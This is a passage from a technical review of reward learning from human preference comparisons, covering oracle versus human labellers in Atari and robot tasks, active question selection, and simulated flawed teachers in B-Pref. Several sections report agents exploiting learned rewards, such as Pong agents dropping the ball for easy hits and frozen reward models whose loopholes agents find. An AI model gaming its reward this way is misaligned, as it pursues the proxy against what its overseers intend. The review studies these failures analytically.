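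Another test compared learning from comparisons between clips with learning from exact scores for each clip. Agents learned much better from comparisons in robotics, but neither was consistently better in Atari. The main reason for using comparisons, though, was that people found it easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. An oracle is perfectly consistent at both, so the test can't measure that advantage.

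Asking all the questions at the start of training produced a learned reward that captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the ball in play in rallies that repeated endlessly. This problem should also occur when people answer the questions, because it arises when the agent reaches situations that no answer has covered.

### Nine games with demonstrations

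In the later paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used six of the earlier games and added three in which rewards are hard to find by chance: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Their agent first imitated recordings of an expert player and then improved by learning from comparisons. They trained it with a version of DQN instead of A3C and chose clips at random, because searching for disagreement had not helped.

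A full run used 6,800 labels, 500 of them at the start, and shorter runs used half, a quarter or a sixth as many. Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 labels an hour, so a full run would take a person about nine hours to label. The oracle did most of the labelling, with three runs per condition. Contractors labelled only in the set-up with demonstrations, in full-length and half-length runs. The analysis of what the learner had learned from their answers again uses one human run per game.

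Human labels gave better results than the oracle's labels in Beamrider, clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and similar results in most of the other games.

The human advantage on Enduro did not reappear. Without demonstrations, DQN agents trained on the full set of oracle labels scored about 1,600, whereas the oracle-trained agents of 2017, which used A3C, had scored about zero. Changing the learning algorithm therefore reversed the conclusion about people and the oracle on this game. On Qbert, where human labels had failed before, they did about as well as the oracle's, though the new agents started from an expert's demonstrations.

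### Four sources of error

Ibarz and colleagues list four reasons why an agent trained on comparisons might score badly:

1. The learned reward does not fit the answers.
2. The agent fails to maximise the learned reward.
3. The person gives wrong answers by mistake.
4. The person wants something other than a high score.

Only the first two can affect an agent trained by the oracle, whose labels contain no mistakes and follow the score exactly. To check the first, Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. When the learned reward was trained on oracle labels, it was reasonably well aligned with the true reward in most games. They therefore attributed the difference between the human-trained and oracle-trained rewards to mistakes and differing goals.

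To separate these two causes, they had the oracle give wrong answers at different rates, in the same set-up the contractors had used. The contractors made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. Wrong answers at that rate had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes therefore explain part of the poor human result in Montezuma's Revenge, but probably little of the poor results in Pong and Breakout, where differing goals are the likelier cause.

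The experiment has two limitations. Like the 2017 learner, this one allowed for about 5% wrong answers even on easy questions, so it was designed to handle error rates at the lower end of the contractors' range. Mistakes from contractors consistently misreading a particular situation could also do more damage than random mistakes at the same overall rate.

The contractors also labelled new clips less often than the oracle, about once every six hours, or every 12 rounds of training, while the oracle labelled them after every round. The learner therefore had to wait longer for the contractors' corrections. This delay is separate from the four sources of error and may account for some of the difference between people and the oracle.

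### When shaping goes wrong

In Pong and Breakout, the contractor cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The learned reward then sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. The short clips may have encouraged the contractor to favor hits, since a clip lasts 1.7 seconds and a hit is often the only good thing that happens in it. The 2017 instructions also listed hitting the ball first when describing good play in Breakout. If the new contractors received the same guide, they may have been following it.

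In Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a dangerous underground maze, the contractor marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying. The agent learned to be passive, which helps the character survive but makes it less likely to find treasure.

In games that require exploration, the contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but their answers created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues say one might expect people to do better than the oracle in these games. When neither clip contains any points, the oracle can only call a tie, whereas a person can see which character is heading somewhere useful.

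Suppose the answers have taught the learner to give one point for every step towards a ladder, nothing for a step back, and 50 points for climbing the ladder and fetching a key. An agent that paces back and forth below the ladder for 1,000 steps earns 500 points, far more than the 50 for climbing and fetching the key. Each answer was sensible for the clip it judged, but the problem appears when the rewards are added up over a long game, which the person never sees.

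Labelling throughout training prevents some failures of this kind. When Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating the learned reward and trained new agents on it, the agents found loopholes in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and their true scores collapsed while the predicted reward rose. Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation when labels kept arriving, and concluded that keeping a person in the loop is effective. But those labels came from an oracle, which marks a loophole down once clips of it lose points. A contractor who likes to see the paddle hit the ball may keep approving clips that show it, and the Pong agent's incentive to drop the ball persisted even though labels arrived throughout training.

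### Is the oracle an upper bound on people?

People could achieve a better result than the oracle, even though no person can judge a clip's score more accurately than a program that reads it. The oracle is only guaranteed to be right about the clip, while the agent's grade depends on the whole game, and the agent does not always learn more from the clip with more points.

An exact oracle's answers also don't show how much better one clip is than the other. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Ibarz and colleagues' agents never learned to surface, partly because the labels didn't show how much more the game rewards bringing divers up than shooting enemies. A person who hesitated only when two clips were nearly equal would provide some of this information.

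Judged by results, Ant is a clear counterexample to the upper bound, although the contractors succeeded by following a rule that a program could also have followed. Beamrider is weaker evidence. Ibarz and colleagues say the human advantage there was probably due to shaping, but they do not identify the behaviour that the contractors encouraged. Human labels had shown no such advantage on this game in 2017. Scores on the game also depend on other choices. Without demonstrations, oracle-taught agents scored about 10,000 with A3C and 3,000 with DQN, and the DQN agents did better with half the labels than with all of them.

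*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) later gave stronger evidence that results with an oracle are not an upper bound on results with people. It tested its own method and some rivals with human labels and then with an exact oracle. Its own method and one rival did about equally well with both, but another rival, PT+CQL, did much worse with the oracle. Testing PT+CQL only with the oracle would have underestimated how well it works with people.

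An oracle's result can therefore be higher or lower than the result with human labellers. It was higher in Pong and Breakout and lower on Ant, and in all three cases the explanations have more to do with what people were trying to reward than with how carefully they labelled.

### What later researchers changed

One change was to store and reuse human answers. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier benchmarks for relying on oracles, which amount to perfect experts with unlimited time. They collected labels from crowd workers for 30 tasks, filtered them twice to remove poor work, and published them. The agents learn from fixed recordings of behaviour, so nobody has to label while they train. Agents trained on these labels performed competitively with agents trained on carefully designed rewards.

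Stored answers only partly solve the problem of the single human run. Researchers can train on the same human labels with as many seeds as they like, but that doesn't show how results vary between groups of people. Stored answers also can't respond to a new agent's behaviour, so researchers can't use them to test whether continued labelling would have corrected it.

Other researchers made the oracle imitate human failings or compared its answers with people's on the same clips. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), however, uses only an exact oracle in its main experiments, which cover 12 tasks with 12 seeds each. An additional test uses crowd labels from Yuan and colleagues. The paper suggests that crowd labels may mix several different preferences, which may be hard for its algorithms to capture. The main experiments can't reveal this difficulty,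 because a single reward function generates all the answers in each task.

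## Choosing which question to ask: tests on randomly generated users

In the Atari and robot experiments, every simulated user of a given task preferred a high score. But people want different things from a household robot or a self-driving car. To test whether a learner can adapt to individuals, researchers draw a new simulated user at random for each trial and count how many questions the learner needs to work out that user's preferences. The count depends on which questions the learner asks. Christiano and colleagues' search for informative clips sometimes did worse than random choice, but their learner had to fit whole neural networks. When the reward has only a few unknown numbers, a program can estimate how much it would learn from each question.

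### A user made of random weights

These studies assume a linear reward, R = w·φ, which works like the value of a dish in the dinner task. The features φ are measurements of the robot's behaviour, such as its distance from an obstacle, and the weights w measure how much the user cares about each one. The learner knows the features but not the weights.

Zhao's lecture *Alignment and Active Learning in HRI* (2024) gives an example in which the learner starts with six candidate lists of weights, each with a probability of 1/6. After each answer, the learner multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a user with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The chances come from a response model, usually Bradley–Terry.

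To make a simulated user, the experimenter draws a w. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, drew 100 of them, all of length 1 and with every direction equally likely. They graded the learner by the cosine of the angle between the true weights w and an estimate ŵ:

cosine = (w·ŵ) / (|w| × |ŵ|)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Like the EPIC distance, it ignores the scale of the reward. Bıyık and colleagues averaged it over 100 candidates drawn from the learner's current beliefs, so the score also reflects how sure the learner is. For example, if half the candidates lie 37° to one side of the true weights and half lie 37° to the other, their average direction is exactly right but the score is 0.8.

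An estimate can have a high cosine with the true weights and still be seriously wrong about a feature with a small weight. Suppose a driver's true weights are 0.98 for staying in lane and 0.20 for keeping away from other cars. An estimate of 0.98 and −0.20 has a cosine of 0.92, although it describes a driver who likes to be close to other cars.

Drawing weights evenly from all directions also produces some odd users. One of Bıyık and colleagues' tasks, a driving simulation, has four features: closeness to the middle of a lane, deviation from a set speed, alignment with the road and closeness to another car. Half of the random users prefer to be near the other car, and only one in 16 has the same signs on all four weights as a sensible driver would. The score is therefore averaged over a population that hardly resembles real drivers. Random weights are a reasonable way to check that an algorithm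 works for any user, but it may need a different number of questions for real drivers, whose weights are more alike.

### Volume removal and information gain

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses volume removal to choose questions. After an answer, the learner multiplies the probability of each candidate reward function by the chance of that answer under that candidate. Before rescaling, the results add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. The method picks the question with the largest average shortfall.

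This rule would work well if users never made mistakes, because the best question would split the candidates into equal halves and either answer would eliminate one half. But when answers are noisy, the total can shrink even if the learner finds out nothing. If the two options are identical, every user picks each of them half the time. Any answer then multiplies every candidate's probability by 0.5, which removes half the volume but leaves the candidates' relative probabilities unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues proved that no question can score higher than one with identical options.

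They proposed information gain instead, which is

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer given w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the user's answer. The second is how uncertain the user would be, averaged over the candidate weights. A good question is therefore one that the user can answer confidently but the learner can't predict.

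Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that wants to know how fast to reach for a plate. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the user likes speed, with a reward of 1 for each metre per second, and a 40% chance that the user dislikes it, with a reward of −1. It can ask about three pairs of speeds:

| Speeds compared (m/s) | Chance that a user who likes speed picks the faster | Chance that a user who dislikes speed picks the faster | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
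|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| 4 and 6 | 88% | 12% | 0.488 | 0.46 |
| 3 and 7 | 98% | 2% | 0.481 | 0.84 |

Volume removal favours asking the user to choose between speeds of 4.9 and 5.1, which a person could hardly tell apart. If the user picks the faster speed, the robot's belief that the user likes speed rises only from 60% to 65%. With speeds of 3 and 7, the same answer would raise it to 99%. Volume removal makes this poor choice because it scores a question only by the overall chance of each answer, and this pair brings that chance closest to 50%.

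The method had still worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search for the best question usually got stuck before finding the identical pair, and returned a question that scored worse on the method's measure but was more useful.

### Results with simulated users

Sadigh and colleagues tested volume removal in simulated driving. It found the desired reward faster than a method that chose questions without considering how informative they would be, and faster than a version that did not construct its own questions.

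Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain on the driving task and three others: an abstract system with linear dynamics, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches past obstacles. Their standard response model is the Bradley–Terry rule with β = 1, which the simulated users evidently follow. They scaled the features to variance 1 under random actions. If the features are also uncorrelated, two random clips typically differ in reward by about 1.4, so a simulated user picks the better one about 80% of the time.

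Information gain learned faster on all four tasks. Its questions also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal's, especially early on, and slightly fewer than random questions. The ranking was the same on three of the tasks when the program searched all possible questions instead of a list of 500,000 random ones. The researchers left out the fourth task, Fetch, because the search would have taken too long.

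In some runs, users could also answer "about equal". This option helped both methods and prevented identical clips from being the best question for volume removal. But the response model for it is not very realistic. With the setting Bıyık and colleagues used, a simulated user who sees two identical clips calls them about equal only 46% of the time and otherwise picks one at random, whereas most people would say "about equal" nearly every time.

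### Results with people

The user study had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot, whose task was slightly simpler than the simulated version. Participants first ranked the features, described in plain language, to encourage them to be consistent. They then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each method, without knowing which method had chosen each question.

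Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so Bıyık and colleagues could not compute a cosine. They measured three other things:

- After each question, participants rated how easy it was to choose, on a scale from 1 to 7. They found the questions chosen by information gain easier on all three tasks.
- Participants also said whether they could tell the two options apart. Volume removal produced more pairs that they couldn't, and the difference was statistically significant for driving and tossing but not for Fetch.
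- At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants saw the best behaviour according to each method's learned weights and said which fitted their preferences better. On both tasks they significantly preferred the one learned through information gain.

The two methods therefore ranked the same with real people as with simulated users. The evidence for easier questions is stronger than the evidence for better learning, which comes from one comparison per person per task after 15 questions. That comparison may also be slightly biased. As the paper describes it, participants rated their agreement with a statement that the information-gain behaviour was the better match, and some people tend to agree with any statement they are given. The significance test for the ease ratings was a two-sample test, which ignores that the same people rated both methods. If it also treated each person's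 15 ratings as independent, it overstated the certainty.

The study doesn't show how many questions information gain saves with real people, since the learning curves measured this only for simulated users. It also didn't test random questions, which people might have found almost as easy to answer, because they led to almost as few wrong answers as information gain in the simulations. Sadigh and colleagues also ran a user study of volume removal, but they based their claim that it learns faster than competing methods on simulations.

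### When the learner and the user share a model

To calculate information gain, the learner needs an estimate of how often a user with given weights would pick each option. In Bıyık and colleagues' main simulations, the formula that supplied this estimate also generated the simulated users' answers. This matched model lets the learner interpret each answer correctly and identify in advance which questions the user will find hard.

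Real people may find other questions hard. Suppose that when the robot moves at 3 and 7 metres per second, its arm also follows very different paths, which distract people so that they pick the speed they prefer only 75% of the time. The question is then worth 0.18 bits instead of 0.84. If people answer the question about 4 and 6 as the formula predicts, that question is worth 0.46 bits and is now the best of the three. The learner would still ask about 3 and 7, because it doesn't know that people find the question hard. It would also be too confident in the answer. If the person picked the faster speed, the learner would be 99% sure that the person likes speed, when it should be 82% sure. Neither mistake can happen in a simulation with a matched model.

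The formula also treats two kinds of hard question the same way. Two clips may be hard to choose between because they look alike, or because they look different but are equally good. A simulated user picks at random in both cases, but a person may get annoyed in the first and think for a long time in the second. The user study measured both kinds of difficulty by asking whether the choice was easy and whether the options looked different.

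Matched simulations are useful for checking that an algorithm works as intended, because a method that fails even when its assumptions are true probably has a bug or a poor approximation. They also show how the choice of questions affects learning speed. Both of Bıyık and colleagues' methods used the same response model to interpret answers, so the difference in speed came from the questions. However, a model that is wrong about how sure users will be could harm information gain more than volume removal. Volume removal uses the model only to predict the overall chance of each answer, while information gain also uses it to predict how sure each user will be. The user study is valuable because it shows that information gain's advantage didn't disappear with people, whose answers don't follow the formula exactly.

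Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited by the accuracy of the response model. In one additional simulation, each user had a different threshold for noticing a difference between two clips, and the learner didn't know the threshold. Offering "about equal" as an answer still helped, though less than when the learner knew it. The learner still knew the form of the response rule, so this simulation tests the effect of an unknown threshold rather than a wrong model.

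The paper also gives each question a cost, and the learner stops once no question is worth more than its cost. Bıyık and colleagues tuned the cost on 100 simulated users and tested the rule on 100 others, where it stopped at nearly the best time. The new users had different weights but presumably answered the same way. With people who make more mistakes than the formula predicts, the learner would become sure too quickly and might stop too early. The user study couldn't have shown this because everyone answered a fixed number of questions.

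### Generating answers from a different rule

The remedy is to have the simulated users answer by a rule that the learner doesn't assume. If one method still beats another under several such rules, the result is less likely to depend on a match between the users' rule and the learner's model. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment where the rule seems to match the model and two where it doesn't.

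Their learner represents the user as a point in the same space as the options and assumes that the user prefers whichever option is closer. The chance of choosing p over q is

P(p over q) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), with f = (D_q − D_p) / (σ₀ × √(D_q² + D_p²))

where D_p and D_q are the squared distances from the user to each option, and σ₀ sets the amount of noise. Unlike in the usual model, the user is unsure when the options are very close together and also when they are very far apart. Take a user at position 1 on a line, with σ₀ = 0.3. Asked to choose between −0.1 and 0.1, the user picks the closer option 71% of the time. For −1 and 1 the figure is 97%, but for −10 and 10 it falls back to 71%. The Bradley–Terry model, applied to the squared distances with β = 1, gives 60%, 98% and practically 100%.

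Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people find very different items hard to compare because the items lack a common basis. This is plausible for a novel and a bicycle, but the paper includes no test of it on people. In an earlier version, which Nadagouda and Davenport presented in *Active query synthesis for preference learning*, confidence also peaked at an ideal distance but depended only on how far apart the two items were.

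The new method, Info-Synth, constructs the most informative pair directly instead of searching a list. It centres the pair on its current estimate of the user, so that both answers are about equally likely. It then places the two options a moderate distance apart along the direction in which that estimate is least certain.

In the first experiment, Nadagouda and colleagues drew users and items at random and measured the squared error of the estimated position. Info-Synth did better than both random questions and an older method for constructing questions. They acknowledge that the older method is not a perfect baseline because it wasn't designed for this response model. Info-Synth assumes the rule that generated the answers and the older method assumes a different one, so the comparison appears to favour Info-Synth. The results fit this explanation. The two methods performed very similarly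 with σ₀ = 0.001, when users almost never make mistakes, and the gap was clear only with σ₀ = 0.1.

The experiment also had only five trials, each with a new user. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the 95% interval for the average extends 1.24s on either side with five users, and 0.20s with the 100 that Bıyık and colleagues used. Adding random users of this kind takes only computing time, so there is little reason to stop at five.

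The second experiment used recorded choices by real people between two summaries of a Reddit post. The main results are for one person with 1,874 recorded comparisons, and the appendix adds two people with 1,010 and 837. The learner picked questions the person had already answered, and Nadagouda and colleagues measured how well it predicted the person's choices. No formula generated these answers, so the learner's response model had no built-in advantage. A shortcut based on Info-Synth predicted about as well as a full search through all the questions and took much less time, which supports the claim that it saves computing. This isn't evidence that the new response model describes people better than the old one, because the comparison with the full search didn't test a rival model.

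In the third experiment, the learner tuned three settings that control how a simulated wheeled robot follows a path. The simulated user compared two runs by how far the robot strayed from the path, and was more likely to pick the better run when the difference was larger. The learner instead assumed that the user preferred whichever settings were closer to an ideal combination. Even with this mismatch, Info-Synth did best in every comparison, although a search through a list of candidates sometimes matched it. Random questions did worst. This is better evidence for choosing questions actively than the first experiment, because the advantage did not depend on the learner's model matching how the user answered.

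But the simulated user in this test becomes more certain as the difference between two runs grows, so the test can't show whether Info-Synth's tendency to avoid very different pairs would help a person. Nadagouda and colleagues motivate the task by noting that engineers judge a robot's movement by intuition, for instance when deciding it is too jittery. The simulated user judges only distance from the path, so it would accept a jittery run that stayed close to the path.

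## B-Pref: simulated teachers that make mistakes

A simulated user can also differ from the learner's assumptions by having specific human failings. In 2021, Lee and colleagues built several such users into B-Pref, a benchmark for agents that learn from comparisons of clips. Each of these simulated teachers modifies an exact oracle by adding one habit, such as occasionally giving the wrong answer or judging a clip mostly by its last moments. Researchers can measure how well a method learns from a perfect teacher and how much worse it does with the flawed ones.

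### How a teacher answers

A single short algorithm produces all the teachers. Given two clips, it goes through four steps:

1. If both clips earn less than a threshold, δ_skip, the teacher discards the pair. A person might do the same when neither clip shows anything worth rewarding.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, δ_equal, the teacher answers "equal".
3. Otherwise, the teacher chooses a clip by the Bradley–Terry rule with rationality constant β. A factor γ discounts early moments, so the last step of a clip counts in full, the step before it counts γ times as much, the one before that γ² times as much, and so on.
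4. With probability ε, the teacher reverses the choice.

Take the clips worth 5 and 4 again, with β = 1, ε = 0.1, no discounting and both thresholds at zero. Step 3 picks the better clip with probability 0.731. The final answer is right if that choice was right and the teacher didn't reverse it, or if it was wrong and the teacher did:

0.731 × 0.9 + 0.269 × 0.1 = 0.685

Discounting earlier steps can change which clip looks better. Suppose one clip earns rewards of 2, 0 and 0 in its three steps, and another earns 0, 0 and 1.8. The first has the higher total, but with γ = 0.9 its reward of 2 counts as only 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, while the 1.8 counts in full. A teacher with no other flaw therefore picks the second clip every time. The effect is stronger in longer clips. B-Pref's clips of walking robots last 50 steps, and with γ = 0.9 the last seven steps carry more than half of the weight.

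Lee and colleagues defined six teachers:

| Teacher | Setting | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | No flaws | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Makes random errors, mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten at random |
| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | Discards pairs in which both clips earn little |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | Calls close pairs equal |
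| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |

Reward scales differ between tasks, so Lee and colleagues set both thresholds to a tenth of what the agent currently earns in an average clip. If that average is 25, the Skip teacher discards pairs in which both clips earn less than 2.5, and the Equal teacher calls two clips equal if they are less than 2.5 apart. The thresholds rise as the agent improves, so the Equal teacher may prefer one of two clips early in training but call the same two equal later.

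### The learners and the tasks

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is their version of Christiano and colleagues' method. It uses PPO, a more recent reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns only from the agent's latest experience. In PEBBLE, which three of the same researchers had introduced separately, the agent explores before it asks any questions. It earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. The agent then learns from all its past experience, and recalculates the rewards for that experience whenever the learned reward changes.

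To make the comparison fairer, Lee and colleagues gave both methods the exploration phase and had both choose the clips on which three reward networks disagreed most. The two methods then differ mainly in how they use experience.

In two of the tasks, a two-legged robot (Walker) and a four-legged one (Quadruped) learn to walk. In the other two, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. PEBBLE received between 500 and 2,000 labels on the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on the arm tasks. Lee and colleagues ran each combination ten times and reported the interquartile mean with a 95% confidence interval. They measured performance by normalised return on the walking tasks and by success rate on the arm tasks.

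### Results with the six teachers

PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks, and the difference was especially large with the robot arm. Both methods learned fairly well from the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc.

Reversing one answer in ten did a surprising amount of damage, given that Ibarz and colleagues had found that error rates of 5% to 10% made little difference in most Atari games. Their agents started from an expert's demonstrations and received up to 6,800 labels, far more than B-Pref's walking robots did. This probably matters more than the fact that their learner allowed for random answers. When Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE to expect the chosen clip to win with a probability of 95% instead of 100%, it helped only marginally.

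On Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the perfect oracle. Equal probably helped because the oracle gives the same answer for clips worth 25.1 and 25.0 as for clips worth 25 and 5, which trains the learner to predict different rewards for clips of nearly equal value. An "equal" label trains it to predict similar rewards instead.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a method for learning from unreliable labels, reports new runs of PEBBLE on Quadruped. PEBBLE scored 620 with the Oracle teacher, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip. Each score is an average of only five runs, and the Oracle runs varied widely (standard deviation 194). The gains over Oracle are 1.2 and 1.7 times their standard errors, so they could be due to chance. The RIME method also scored higher with Equal and Skip than with Oracle, but another method, MRN, scored slightly lower,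 so the advantage may depend on the learning method.

Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing questions for PEBBLE on Quadruped. Besides random choice, they tried two uncertainty rules, one selecting pairs on which the reward networks disagreed and the other selecting pairs for which one network's prediction was closest to 50%. They also tried a coverage rule, which selected pairs to include as wide a variety of behaviour as possible, and combined it with each uncertainty rule. The uncertainty rules alone worked best. The rules that included coverage were no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

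The Equal teacher answered "equal" more often for uncertain pairs, but the agents still learned more from them. This suggests that close pairs are worth asking about if the teacher can call them equal. However, a test with simulated teachers again leaves out the extra effort a person may need to judge such pairs.

### Random and systematic mistakes

The Mistake teacher's errors are independent of one another and of the clips, so a learner with enough labels can still infer the correct order of every pair.

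Cheng and colleagues found that extra labels can help substantially. With 30% of answers reversed, doubling the labels from 500 to 1,000 raised RIME's score on Walker from 493 to 741. On the button task, doubling them from 10,000 to 20,000 raised RIME's success rate from 39% to 80%.

Human errors are more likely to cluster on clips that are hard to judge, where extra labels don't help. An agent that learns from such labels can make the errors more frequent, because it seeks the behaviour with the highest learned reward. Suppose a labeller always mistakes a robot's forward fall for a fast stride and prefers it. Even if such falls appear in only 10% of the pairs at first, the agent would learn to fall, and later pairs would contain more falls for the labeller to misjudge.

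Only one of B-Pref's teachers, Myopic, makes systematic mistakes, always giving the same wrong answer to the same pair. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, PEBBLE's average score on Quadruped was almost the same with Myopic (623) as with the oracle (620), but on Walker it fell from 877 with the oracle to 763 with Myopic. These mistakes may do limited harm in walking tasks because walking is repetitive, so the end of a clip usually looks like the rest. They could do more harm in a task where the most important event often happens early in the clip.

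Stoc is closer to a person in that it errs more often on close pairs, but "close" here means only that the rewards are similar. A person can also misjudge two clips with very different rewards, as the labeller who prefers falls does.

Lee and colleagues point out that their learners assume the Bradley–Terry model and are given no information about the teacher's flaws. They suggest that future learners could estimate those flaws and allow for them. They don't discuss the difference between random and systematic error.

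### How realistic are the settings?

Lee and colleagues give no evidence from human labellers for their choices of β = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. They say that testing with real people would be ideal but too slow for a benchmark, and that without access to a person's reward function they would have no standard to grade against. They instead simulate a wide range of flaws, and acknowledge that no single simulated teacher might describe a person accurately.

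These are good reasons to simulate, but they don't justify these particular values. An error rate of 10% is at the top of the range that Ibarz and colleagues measured for their contractors, so it is reasonable for people with similar training and tasks. The values of β and γ would need to be measured separately, which researchers could do by having people label the same clips as the simulated teachers. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues did this for the oracle in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*.

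Another problem with β is that its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If a task's designer multiplied every reward by ten, the Stoc teacher's accuracy on the clips worth 5 and 4 would rise from 73% to more than 99.99%.

The teacher's error rate also depends on the length of the clips. If one clip earns 0.02 more per step than the other, the difference adds up to 1 over the 50 steps of a walking clip, and the teacher is right 73% of the time. Over the 25 steps of an arm clip, the difference adds up to 0.5, and the teacher is right 62% of the time. Lee and colleagues adjusted the thresholds for Skip and Equal to the scale of each task, but kept β at 1 throughout. A method may therefore seem to handle noise better on one task than on another only because the Stoc teacher makes fewer mistakes there. Reporting the teacher's error rate on each task would solve this.

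B-Pref also tests each flaw separately, to isolate its effect. Lee and colleagues note that the software makes it easy to combine flaws, but the effect of a combination can't be found by adding up the results for single flaws. For example, a Stoc teacher has to choose even when two clips are almost equally good, and is then wrong nearly half the time. If it could also call clips equal when they were less than 2.5 apart, its error rate on any remaining pair would be at most 7.6%. On the other hand, a teacher who was both short-sighted and careless might be worse than either flaw alone would suggest. People have several of these habits at once, so tests of combinations would be more informative about real people.

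### Accuracy, availability and knowledge

Other researchers describe simulated users by how often they are right. Bignold and colleagues list seven characteristics of human advisers: accuracy, availability (how often the adviser gives any advice), knowledge level (how much of the problem the adviser understands), delay, changing goals, preconceptions about the agent, and a tendency towards praise or criticism.

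Bignold and colleagues tested accuracy and availability on Mountain Car, a simple problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. The adviser gave the car an extra reward of 1 for accelerating in the direction it was already moving, and −1 for doing the opposite. They varied accuracy and availability from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, which made 36 simulated users, and ran each one 100 times.

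The agent learned much faster with even a little accurate advice, and additional advice helped less and less. Performance fell quickly as accuracy declined, with the largest drop at 40%. Simple arithmetic explains why. If the adviser is right with probability a, the average extra reward for a good action is

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

This is 0.2 at 60% accuracy and −0.2 at 40%, so below 50% the adviser is on average punishing good actions.

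Accuracy has the same meaning in every task, which makes it easier to interpret than β. This experiment also tested a range of accuracies, whereas B-Pref used a single setting for each flaw, so researchers who have measured how accurate people are can look up the corresponding result. But the simulated errors were random, so the lookup would be unreliable for people who make systematic errors.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) also describes each simulated trainer by a single probability of being right, C, which the learner estimates during training. It builds on an older method, Advise, in which each "right" verdict from a trainer multiplies the odds that an action is good by C / (1 − C). This factor is 4 when C = 0.8 and 1/4 when C = 0.2, so a trainer who is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as one who is right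 80% of the time, provided the learner knows it.

This no longer works if a trainer's reliability depends on the situation. If a learner assumes C = 0.8 everywhere, then in a confusing situation where the trainer is usually wrong, most verdicts will make the learner more confident in the wrong action.

The knowledge level in Bignold and colleagues' list suits errors of this kind better because it can vary across the problem. They suggest simulating it by restricting an adviser to part of the environment, and simulating preconceptions by using a partly trained agent as the adviser. Their experiment included neither.

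A learner can also turn a teacher's random mistake into a systematic one by remembering it. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that stores advice and reuses it whenever the same conditions arise. This saves the adviser from repeating it, but an agent that keeps following one piece of wrong advice will never learn the best behaviour. The agent therefore gradually relies less on stored advice and more on its own experience.

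### How later researchers used the teachers

Cheng and colleagues designed RIME mainly for the Mistake teacher, because it had hurt performance the most in B-Pref. RIME uses the reward it has learned so far to estimate how probable each label is. It discards labels that seem too improbable and reverses those with a probability below one in a thousand. RIME also pretrains its reward model to predict the exploration reward before the agent queries the teacher.

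RIME was clearly better than PEBBLE on five of six tasks when Cheng and colleagues averaged the results over five error rates of up to 30%. On the sixth task, the two were about equal. The experiment also shows the risk of choosing a method by testing it only with an oracle. MRN was designed to learn from fewer labels, and with the oracle it had a higher average than PEBBLE on the three tasks below. With the Mistake teacher, PEBBLE was ahead on all three:

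| Task | Oracle: MRN | Oracle: PEBBLE | Mistake: MRN | Mistake: PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (score) | 914 | 877 | 537 | 692 |
| Quadruped (score) | 683 | 620 | 140 | 209 |
| Hammer (success rate) | 67% | 37% | 6% | 26% |

The oracle results come from only five runs per task, so MRN's lead there could be due to chance. Even so, someone who saw only those results would probably have picked MRN.

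RIME works when most labels are correct and the wrong ones stand out. If a labeller consistently prefers falls, the learned reward will favour falls too. RIME might then discard or reverse the occasional correct label because it would look improbable.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with people. Five students with no background in robotics compared clips of Hopper, the one-legged robot, and were told only that it should learn to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels differed from those given by a reward function that experts had written. With 100 labels, RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and did significantly better than PEBBLE.

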